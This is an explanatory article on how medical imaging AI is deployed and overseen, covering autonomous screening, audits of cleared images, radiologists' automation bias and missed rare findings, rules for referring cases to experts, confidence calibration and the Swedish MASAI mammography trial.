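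The error rates help explain why. In 1991 Jos Willems and colleagues tested nine programs and eight cardiologists on the ECGs of 1,220 patients whose diagnoses had been established without the ECG. The median program was right 69.7% of the time and the median cardiologist 76.3%. Atman Shah and Stanley Rubin reported in 2007 that a computer correctly identified the heart's normal rhythm in 95% of cases but other rhythms in only 53.5%. In 2004 Frank Bogun and colleagues examined 2,298 ECGs that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that doctors often treat with blood thinners, and found that the label was wrong for 19%.

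These programs predate deep learning, and newer ones may well do better. But the results suggest a computer could have cleared some normal ECGs long ago. Hospitals had little reason to let it, because a cardiologist can check a trace quickly, and a wrong answer can lead to harmful treatment the same day.

An automated external defibrillator, the kind found in airports and offices, reads an ECG without a doctor checking the result. It analyses the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and allows a shock only if it detects a rhythm that a shock can correct. The user is often a bystander who could not interpret the trace. The device only has to distinguish rhythms that a shock can correct from those it can't, and people are supposed to attach it only to someone who is unresponsive and not breathing normally. If it misses a treatable rhythm, the patient is usually no worse off than without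 it.

### What made it possible to remove the expert

All these systems can give only a few answers. LumineticsCore and the defibrillator also address a narrow question. ChestLink and AutoPap have to judge whether anything in an image is abnormal, which is close to the radiologist's own question. Their task is manageable because they may report only "normal", and only when confidence is high. An unfamiliar disease does no harm if the software detects enough of a difference to pass the image to a human. The remaining danger is that the software classifies the image as normal.

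The population examined also has to be limited, because it determines what can go wrong and how often. LumineticsCore's intended use excludes people already diagnosed with retinopathy. The visa centres examined permit applicants, most of whom felt well. Using the visa centres' software in a hospital emergency department would be much riskier.

An expert must be available for cases the software can't decide. This adds little work with ChestLink, because the hospital's radiologists would have read the X-rays anyway. It is harder to arrange in a family doctor's office, where every unreadable photograph means an appointment elsewhere. In the German hospital, over a third of patients would have needed such an appointment because of unreadable photographs alone. A country with very few ophthalmologists would have the most to gain from the software but might not be able to offer those appointments.

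Finally, the harm from what the system misses or does not look for has to be tolerable, which depends on what would happen without the system. In a randomised trial described by Retinal Physician, all the young people with diabetes who were offered AI screening at their clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. If 100 people have retinopathy and 22 of them see a specialist who never makes a mistake, 22 cases will be found, whereas testing all 100 with a sensitivity of 87% would find 87. Patients still have to see a specialist for treatment, but *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) found that AI screening was associated with more at-risk patients doing so.

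Autonomous software brings no such gain in coverage when it reads chest X-rays in a hospital that has radiologists. A radiologist would have read them anyway, even if weeks later, so the software has to be compared with a radiologist rather than with no test. That may be why autonomous reading became established for eye clinics' waiting lists before it did in radiology departments, although chest X-rays are far more common than AI eye tests.

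An abdominal CT scan for unexplained weight loss meets almost none of these conditions. There are many possible answers, many of the patients are ill, and the doctor ordered the scan to find whatever is there.

### How to audit a system when nobody else reads the image

When radiologists read every X-ray, a hospital can compare their reports with the software's results. Once the software clears X-rays alone, the hospital loses that comparison for the cleared X-rays, which are where any missed disease would be. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays. The evaluation of automated eye screening in England used the same method, with people reviewing a random 10% of the negative results.

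The hospital in the earlier example can use such a sample to estimate the software's sensitivity:

estimated sensitivity = abnormal X-rays flagged ÷ (abnormal X-rays flagged + mistakes found in the sample ÷ share re-read).

If radiologists find 1,980 abnormal X-rays among those the software flagged, and find two more by re-reading 10% of those it cleared, then the software missed an estimated 20 in total. Its estimated sensitivity is therefore 1,980 ÷ (1,980 + 20) = 99%.

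Chance could easily turn the expected two mistakes into zero or four. If the hospital investigates whenever it finds five or more mistakes in a sample of this size, it will have a false alarm about 5% of the time when sensitivity is still 99%. If sensitivity has fallen to 95%, the sample will contain ten mistakes on average, and the hospital will notice about 97% of the time. It will notice a fall to 97% only about 70% of the time. The audit uses about 320 of the 3,220 readings saved, which seems reasonable. But a small hospital might need years to collect 10,000 X-rays, so it would do better to pool its results with other hospitals.

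These figures assume that the radiologists find every mistake in the sample, but they will miss some. They may also look less carefully if they know that the software has already classified an X-ray as normal. A hospital can avoid this by mixing the sample into their ordinary work without marking it.

Repeated audits are necessary because of drift, a change in performance after a system goes into use. A new scanner, a different mix of patients or a revised definition of disease can cause it. Even without re-reading, a sudden rise in unreadable images or in the share of X-rays cleared suggests that something has changed. But a serious loss of sensitivity may barely affect these figures. In the example, a fall in sensitivity from 99% to 95% would add 80 missed patients but raise the share of X-rays cleared only from 32.2% to 33.0%.

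Waiting for complaints is even less reliable. Nash and colleagues expect reports of harm to be insufficient because people report few of the problems they have with medical devices. It is more reliable to link cleared images to later diagnoses, as the Sheffield lung cancer study did. This should be easiest in diabetic eye screening, because patients are supposed to return every year, and a photograph that shows advanced disease is a reason to recheck the previous one.

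A manufacturer's software update can also cause a sudden change, as Waymo's did with its school bus fault. The FDA's decision on IDx-DR required a written protocol stating how large a change in the device would need a new submission before sale. This covers changes the manufacturer makes knowingly, but an update with an unexpected side effect could still pass as minor. The problem might first show up in the hospital's own sample of re-read images.

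## Does the human reviewer catch the machine's errors?

Radiologists who review every image can protect patients from the software's mistakes only if they notice them. Good software makes few mistakes, so reviewers spend most of the day agreeing with correct answers, and people are bad at watching for rare errors in this kind of task.

### Rare targets are easy to miss

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did, according to Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Psychologists call this rise in misses as targets become rarer the prevalence effect. One explanation is that people who seldom find anything give up sooner and want more evidence before they report a target.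 Another is that their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 members of the public and attribute most of the misses to this.

Specialists also miss more findings when those findings are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Half showed cancer, but they were spread out enough that cancers rose only from about 0.3% to 1% of the whole workload. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

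The radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, so prevalence was not the only difference. But they should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real. They also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% versus 27%), which is consistent with the prevalence effect, though that difference could be due to chance.

A particular sign of disease can be far rarer than the disease itself. Mitroff and Biggs write in *The ultra-rare-item effect* that architectural distortion, a sign of possible breast cancer, appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. They analysed data from a phone game that imitates airport baggage screening. Players found 92% of the prohibited items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items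 Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Professionals may do better, since misses in a game have no real consequences. But if people who review AI output also miss rare items more often, improving the software will make them worse at catching the errors that remain, because those errors will be rarer.

### Looking without seeing

Radiologists can also miss something large and unexpected because they are looking for something else, an effect called inattentional blindness. For *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in CT scans of the lungs. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not see it, although most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

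*Inattentional blindness in medicine* lists five studies of whether radiologists miss things they aren't looking for. Some used findings that matter to patients, rather than a gorilla, which a radiologist might reasonably ignore. In 2021 Lauren Williams and colleagues had 50 radiologists check CT scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a breast mass nine centimetres across. Two thirds of the radiologists missed it. When the researchers asked 30 radiologists to look for a wider range of abnormalities, only 3% missed it. A reviewer who only checks a detector's answer about nodules is in the same position as the first group. The reviewer has to read the whole image to catch abnormalities the detector wasn't designed to find.

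Finding one abnormality also makes people more likely to miss another. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search, and it accounts for up to a third of some types of reading error, according to *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021). The evidence is mixed on whether readers stop too early, as the name implies. In one early experiment, radiologists spent as long on X-rays with two abnormalities as on X-rays with one, and still missed more.

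*Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of early stopping. The researchers hid faint faces in pictures of forests and asked 60 laypeople and a smaller group of radiologists to find them all, with about 30 seconds per picture. Both groups were more likely to miss a hard-to-see face if the picture also contained an easy one, and the people who stopped soonest after finding the easy face missed the most. The experiment did not involve AI, but software that marks an obvious fracture could also make a reader more likely to miss a second one.

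### What happens when the advice is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal to almost certainly cancer. For each one, the radiologists saw a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

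| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), which gives the most experienced group's average as more than 15 years. Even these radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

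The drop is too large to be chance, but the figures do not predict what would happen in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the radiologists were responding to a simulated product. They would soon stop trusting a real one that was wrong 30% of the time. The comparison is also between right and wrong advice, so it does not show how accurate the radiologists would have been without advice.

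A smaller experiment used real software errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) on 20 scans, once with AI and once without. Some of the software's marks were false alarms on harmless variants, such as an artery that splits and rejoins. Inexperienced readers called those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Knowledge of normal variation seems to have protected the very experienced readers, though each group was very small.

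The AI's advice can also change how confident a reader is without changing the diagnosis. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology trainees why they had revised their assessments after seeing the AI's result. They often changed a grade because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, so the AI's result had reassured them without making them look again.

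### Counting the same evidence twice

A larger experiment found a more complicated problem than automation bias, the tendency of radiologists to trust AI too much. The 227 radiologists who set sliders for Stanford's chest X-rays also read some of the cases with predictions from CheXpert. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) analysed two broad categories of finding: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. They again measured the readings against the panel of chest specialists.

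CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions shrank the average gap between their estimates and CheXpert's by 18%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when they gave a finding a very low probability and reduced it when they gave an intermediate one. The patient's history, which CheXpert did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

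Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. In simplified form,

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading).

Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would count only what the AI's evidence added to the radiologist's own. The radiologists instead gave the AI's evidence too little weight and treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

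Suppose 10% of patients have a certain disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that makes the disease nine times as likely, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. The software also gives a probability of 50%, but it is reacting to the same shadow and adds no new evidence, so the radiologist should stay at 50%. A radiologist who treats the software's result as independent evidence multiplies the odds by nine again, reaching 9 to 1, or 90%. Giving the software half weight (*b* = 0.5) multiplies the odds by three, which still leads to 75%. A radiologist can therefore underweight the software's output and still be misled by it.

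### Choosing better reviewers

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) examined how AI affected 140 of the same radiologists across 15 findings. With AI, some radiologists' estimates were 1.4 points closer to the specialists' on a 100-point scale, and others' were 1.3 points further away. Years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not predict who would benefit, so assigning the reviewing to senior staff may not protect a hospital from bad AI advice.

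Radiologists' skill did not reliably predict how much they benefited from AI either. In a simple analysis, the weakest radiologists seemed to gain the most, but this pattern largely disappeared when Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and benefit on another. Someone who happens to do badly on one set of cases will usually do better on the next, with or without AI, and this can look like a benefit of AI in a simple analysis. Larger errors in the software's predictions, however, led to worse results for the radiologists.

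This does not necessarily contradict the mammogram experiment. Dratsch and colleagues measured how well radiologists resisted wrong advice, whereas Yu's team measured the effect of all the advice, right and wrong. Senior radiologists who resist wrong advice may also benefit little from correct advice.

More recent evidence on how radiologists perform with AI is mixed. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026) pooled studies of three-dimensional mammography and found no significant improvement with AI on any measure, for either junior or senior radiologists. Aidoc's comparison of reports written with and without its drafts suggests an improvement, though Aidoc sells the software.

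### The record of computer-aided detection

Mammography has already had one disappointment with computer-aided detection software. In 1998 the FDA approved the first such program, which marked suspicious areas on mammograms for the radiologist to check. The technology came to be used in most American breast screening and, according to an estimate cited by Kunar, cost more than $400 million a year.

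Large studies of ordinary practice found little benefit from the detection software. In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported that specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% at centres that adopted the software, and biopsies rose by about a fifth, with no clear gain in sensitivity. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared about 500,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without, and specificity was almost the same. Radiologists who worked both ways found a smaller share of the cancers when they used the software.

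Kunar suggests that part of the problem was that developers tested these systems on sets of mammograms in which many showed cancer. In her earlier experiments, volunteers found more cancers when the software marked the right place, but missed many more when it marked the wrong place or nothing. In screening, where cancer is rare and readers are already prone to miss it, the additional misses may have cancelled the gains.

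Today's networks are much more accurate and make fewer false marks, so they may well do better. But the episode shows that good results for the software, or for radiologists in a laboratory, are weak evidence of what will happen in a clinic.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer who relies on software for long enough may also become worse at working without it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI during colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI highlighted possible growths, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4%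 to 22.4%.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But a before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused it. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, which would have helped to rule out such explanations.

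Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for a prompt and searched less actively without one. That habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but just as bad for a patient examined without the software. A radiologist with the same habit would be less likely to catch what the software misses.

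### When review adds errors

Even an attentive reviewer can make the results worse by overruling correct answers. Suppose software is wrong in 100 of 10,000 cases. The reviewer catches 60 of those errors, which leaves 40, but also overrules 1% of the 9,900 correct answers, which adds 99. The total is 139 errors after review, compared with 100 without it.

Let *e* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

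*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

In the example, the reviewer would have to spoil fewer than about 0.6% of the correct answers to break even. The condition can also be written as a minimum error rate for the machine:

*e* > *f* ÷ (*c* + *f*).

For this reviewer the minimum is 0.01 ÷ 0.61, or about 1.6%. The table shows how the same reviewer affects better and worse machines.

| Machine's errors in 10,000 cases | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
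|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 95 | 295 |
| 164 | 98 | 98 | 164 |
| 100 | 60 | 99 | 139 |
| 20 | 12 | 100 | 108 |

As the software improves, review goes from valuable to harmful, even if the reviewer stays equally good. The prevalence effect would make the bottom row worse, because the reviewer would probably catch fewer than 60% of such rare errors.

In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the machine's wrong grades but changed 17.7% of its right grades to wrong ones. At those rates, their review would reduce errors only if the machine were wrong more than 28% of the time. For inexperienced radiologists, the threshold is about 51%. The real thresholds are probably less extreme, because neighbouring BI-RADS grades sometimes lead to the same treatment, so choosing the wrong one may do no harm.

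The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are. If the 60 corrected errors were missed tumours and the 99 added ones were unnecessary follow-up scans, most patients would want the review. It would be worthwhile if a missed tumour did more than 1.65 times as much harm as an unnecessary scan (99 ÷ 60). If the reviewer instead dismissed 99 tumours that the software had found, review would be much worse than it looks from the totals. A hospital therefore needs to know which kinds of error its reviewers remove and which they add.

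### Training and warnings

Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that people can safely delegate a task only if they understand it well enough to recognise when the machine is wrong. This is a good reason to keep teaching radiologists to read images unaided, but it is less clear that they can be trained to use AI's advice well.

As training, the radiologists in the Stanford X-ray experiment watched a video, read about the software's accuracy, studied 50 examples of its output and had to pass a comprehension test. They still double-counted the evidence. Longer training with feedback on their own mistakes might work better. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that far more cases would benefit from a human and AI together if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

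Warnings seem to do little to help reviewers catch the machine's errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) cites an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even though the researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

Practice with common targets can counteract the prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only one helped people find more rare targets. In that remedy, people practised in short bursts with common targets and immediate feedback, but they also raised more false alarms afterwards. For someone reviewing AI, that could mean correcting more errors but also changing more correct answers to wrong ones.

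Dratsch suggests showing radiologists the software's confidence level. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?*, describes a system that does this for mammograms. Its reported sensitivity was 93%, but that alone does not show that radiologists became better at rejecting wrong advice. In the Stanford X-ray experiment, radiologists saw the software's probabilities and did worse when its predictions were uncertain.

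### Monitoring disagreements

A hospital can easily count how often its reviewers agree with the software, but it can learn little from the count. In the example with 139 errors, the reviewer agrees with the software in 98.4% of cases. A perfect reviewer would agree in 99%, and one who approved everything without looking would agree in 100%. A very high rate over many cases is a reason for suspicion, but it could also mean that the software is very good.

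The disagreements are more useful. The reviewer in the example overrules the machine in 159 cases, correctly in 60 and wrongly in 99. If another expert settled those 159 cases without knowing which answer was the machine's, the hospital would learn that review was adding errors. It would not have to recheck the other 9,841 cases, because review did not change the answer in any of them.

The hospital needs cases whose answers it already knows to measure what share of the machine's errors the reviewer catches. Evans and colleagues suggest inserting such cases routinely as an audit. None of their radiologists reported recognising an inserted case as out of place. The hospital could use the same method to test a reviewer with deliberately wrong AI results, provided the system kept them out of real patients' records. A reviewer who caught 30 of 50 planted errors would have an estimated catch rate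 of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 74%.

Inserted cases are more useful for measuring reviewers' performance than for improving it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested whether inserting fake targets would keep people alert. People found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, so their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not improve.

### Reading the image before seeing the AI's answer

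If advice biases the first impression, the obvious remedy is to withhold it until the radiologist has reached an opinion. Kunar tested this on 20 students with no medical training, who searched 1,000 mammograms in each of two conditions. A tenth of the mammograms had a cancer pasted in. The students missed 29% of the cancers when the software's marks appeared with the image, and 21% when the marks appeared only after they had given a first answer, which they could then change. Showing the marks later did not significantly increase false alarms.

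The benefit came from cases where the software marked the wrong place. When the mark was right, the students missed more cancers under the second condition, perhaps because they were reluctant to change their minds. Letting people decide whether to see the marks did not work well either. In a separate experiment, students chose to look at them in only 34% of cases and missed 32% of the cancers.

The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. In one part of the Stanford X-ray experiment, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without AI and then again with it. Across the whole experiment, which includes their readings, AI still brought no average gain. American rules required radiologists to read each mammogram unaided before turning on computer-aided detection, but the software still failed to improve screening. One possible reason is that people search less carefully when they know software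 will check for anything they miss. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which readers covered less of the image on their first look if they expected the software's marks to follow.

Reading the image before seeing the AI's output also loses much of the time that AI could save. This order works better with a detector that adds a few marks at the end than with a system that drafts the report. Northwestern's drafts saved 29 seconds per X-ray, and a full unaided reading beforehand would probably have cancelled that saving.

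Fear of a lawsuit could lead a radiologist to accept the AI's answer even when their own careful first reading had shown it to be wrong. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a malpractice case.

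## How can the work be divided between machine and expert?

Reviewing every answer the software gives takes up the expert's time and can add errors. A hospital might do better to let the software settle the cases it handles well and send the rest to a radiologist, if there is a good rule for deciding which cases to send. Most rules use the software's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its own answer.

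### When to answer and when to refer

C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, worked out the standard rule in papers of 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a referral costs *c*, a smaller amount that covers the expert's time. If the software's most likely answer has probability *p*, answering costs 1 − *p* on average. Answering is therefore no more expensive than referring when 1 − *p* ≤ *c*, so the software should

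answer only if *p* ≥ 1 − *c*.

If a hospital would accept 20 referrals to avoid one error, it treats each referral as one-twentieth as bad as an error (*c* = 0.05), and its software should answer only when it is at least 95% confident.

Missing a disease usually does more harm than a false alarm, and weighting the two errors differently gives separate thresholds for clearing and flagging a scan. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a missed disease, 0.1 for a false alarm and 0.01 for a referral to an expert. The software should then clear a scan if the probability of disease is at most 1%, flag it without review if the probability is at least 90%, and refer everything in between.

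The mammogram system that Hall described as a possible remedy for automation bias uses three zones like these. Radiologists still read every mammogram, but the system shows when its positive or negative result is reliable and when they should use their own judgement. In a test, 94.6% of the mammograms that radiologists cleared with this help were free of cancer, compared with 66.4% without AI. Since about a third of the mammograms cleared without AI came from women with cancer, the test set must have contained a far higher share of cancers than ordinary screening, where the benefit could be much smaller.

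Chow's rule also uses a fixed penalty for each referral. In practice, the penalty rises when the experts fall behind, as Waymo's remote assistants did during the San Francisco power cut.

### Allowing for the expert's strengths

Experts find some cases harder than others, which Chow's rule ignores. In learning to defer, a method that David Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, developers train the system on cases for which they have both the true diagnosis and the expert's answer. The system learns to estimate who is more likely to be right about a new case. With the same costs as before, it should refer the case if

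probability that the expert is right − *c* > probability that the software is right.

Suppose the software is 80% confident about each of two scans and *c* is 0.05. Experts are right about 95% of scans like the first and 70% of scans like the second. Chow's rule sends both scans to an expert, but learning to defer sends only the first.

CoDoC, which Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published in 2023, applies this idea to existing detectors. It never processes the image. Developers give it the detector's score, the clinician's answer and the true diagnosis for a set of past cases, and it learns the score ranges in which the clinician was more reliable. It then refers new cases in those ranges to the clinician and accepts the detector's answer for the others.

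On past British mammograms, CoDoC would have cut false alarms by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% compared with the usual two readers, without missing more cancers. For tuberculosis on chest X-rays, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% when used with three of five commercial detectors.

CoDoC's weakness is that it treats all cases with the same score alike. If a detector gives a rare tumour the same low score as thousands of healthy scans, CoDoC will accept the detector's answer for all of them. A version that also used the image might do better, but it would need examples of experts recognising the tumour when the detector missed it.

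### Sets of answers and unfamiliar images

Conformal prediction, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of one. Developers take, for example, 999 cases with known diagnoses that the software did not train on. They record the probability the software gave to the true diagnosis in each case, and find the level that 950 of the 999 probabilities reach. If that level is 12%, the set for a new scan contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 12%. If the software gives a scan 70% for pneumonia, 20% for a tumour and 10% for tuberculosis, the set is "pneumonia or tumour". The hospital can accept the software's diagnosis when the set contains only one, and refer the other scans to an expert.

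If new patients resemble the earlier ones, the set will contain the true diagnosis at least 95% of the time on average. This holds even for poor software, which will produce larger sets. But a disease found in 1 of 1,000 scans could be left out of the set every time it occurs without bringing the average below 95%. Sets with only one diagnosis can also be wrong more than 5% of the time. If half the scans get a single diagnosis and the larger sets always contain the true one, up to 10% of the single diagnoses can be wrong.

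Developers can set a separate level for each disease. A 95% guarantee then requires at least 19 known cases of each disease, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99 cases. With fewer cases, the software must include the disease in every set. A disease that isn't on the software's list cannot appear in any set.

Another approach is to test whether the image itself is unfamiliar. The software measures how far the network's internal description of the image, a long list of numbers, lies from those of the training images, and refers the image to an expert if the distance is too large. This should work well for a knee X-ray sent to a chest detector by mistake. It is less likely to work for a rare tumour a few millimetres wide, because the rest of the image is ordinary. A harmless but unfamiliar implant may produce a much larger distance.

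### Accuracy against coverage

A higher threshold makes the software's answers more accurate but reduces its coverage, the share of cases it settles. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, measured this trade-off with a small vision-language model that gives a probability to each answer on a list of two to seven and chooses one. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Cases | Number | Right answers |
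|---|---|---|
| All | 36,286 | 62.33% |
| Most confident 14.4% | about 5,200 | 92.67% |
| The rest | about 31,100 | about 57% |

The model is clearly more often right when it is more confident. But a hospital that used only the model's confident answers would still need experts for 86% of cases, and about 1 in 14 of the confident answers would be wrong.

The test also differed from clinical work. About 92% of the questions were about figures from medical papers, with four answers to choose from. The rest varied greatly in difficulty. The model correctly answered 94% of questions about children's chest X-rays (normal or pneumonia) but only 52% of those about clinical cases with several images. Its confidence may therefore partly reflect how easy each type of question was, which would do little to help a hospital sort cases of a single type.

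### Confident mistakes on rare cases

All these methods work only if the software's confidence is informative for the kinds of case with the fewest training examples. Suppose it gives a group of rare cases a confidence of 97% but is right about only 60% of them. With *c* = 0.05, Chow's rule lets the software answer them all. The average loss per answer is 0.40, eight times the loss from a referral.

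An ordinary test might not reveal the problem. Suppose a test mixes 100 of these rare cases with 9,900 common ones that also get a confidence of 97%, and the software is right on 97% of the common ones. Its overall accuracy is then 96.6%, which nearly matches its confidence. Yet the rare cases, 1% of the total, account for 40 of the 337 errors.

Twenty rare cases would be enough to expose such a large gap, because only about 12 answers would be right, compared with the 19 implied by the model's confidence. But the tester would have to know which cases to group together. In the collapsed-lung study, researchers noticed the patients without chest drains only after the network had missed many of them. General-purpose models make confident mistakes too, as many did in RadLE 2.0.

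### Training models to state their confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of its answers with a confidence of 80% are correct. Researchers usually sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between the group's accuracy and its average confidence).

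A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, and still be useless for choosing which cases to refer. For example, a model could be right 62% of the time and give every answer a confidence of 62%. Researchers therefore also report an AUC, which here is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one.

The simplest correction for overconfidence, temperature scaling, divides all the network's raw scores by one number before converting them to probabilities. Developers choose the number that makes the probabilities best fit cases with known answers. Most of those cases are common, so the correction may leave the software just as overconfident about rare ones.

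Models that write their answers can also learn to state how confident they are, in words or numbers. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, trained two small models to do this. They prepared four versions of each question, with either the real image or a black one, and either the original answer options or a new set of wrong ones. Each model answered every version ten times, and its share of right answers became the target for its stated confidence. The training also pushed the model to lower its confidence by as much as its accuracy fell when the image was missing, which discourages confidence based only on the wording.

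The table shows the results for one of the models, Google's MedGemma.

| Test questions | Right answers after training | ECE before → after | AUC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training questions | 80.5% | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.628 → 0.926 |
| Unfamiliar, on figures from papers | 46.3% | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.533 → 0.640 |
| Unfamiliar, hardest | 23.4% | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.486 → 0.514 |

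On the hardest questions, the training made the model much less overconfident, but its confidence was still no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Such a model would probably refer most hard cases to an expert, and it could not pick out the few it had got right. This is safe but saves little work.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, trained a small model to draft chest X-ray reports and rate its confidence in each from 0 to 10. A second language model compared each draft with the radiologist's report and gave it a quality score *s* between 0 and 1. The reward during training was proportional to

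*s* × ln *q* + (1 − *s*) × ln(1 − *q*),

where *q* is the stated confidence divided by 10. This is highest when *q* equals *s*, so the model gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence.

The training reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.642 to 0.106 on the collection it used, and from 0.310 to 0.034 on one the model had not seen. The improvement therefore seems to carry over to a different hospital, but since both collections consist of chest X-rays, this is weak evidence about rare diseases. When three raters judged 50 of the reports, the model's confidence separated acceptable reports from unacceptable ones with an AUC of only 0.61.

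In another version, the model rated its confidence in each sentence separately. The radiologists' reports supported about 42% of all 6,317 sentences and 56% of those rated 8 or higher. They supported only 64% of the 53 sentences rated 10, so a radiologist could not safely skip checking even those. Larger models may do better, since both research teams used models far smaller than the leading general-purpose ones.

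### One radiologist or two

The best trial evidence comes from breast screening, where the software determines how many radiologists read a mammogram. MASAI, the Swedish trial that Wachter described, has now reported its full results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI.

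The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The figures in the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The numbers of interval cancers are calculated from the published rates.

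| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened. The increase in recalls was small enough to be due to chance.

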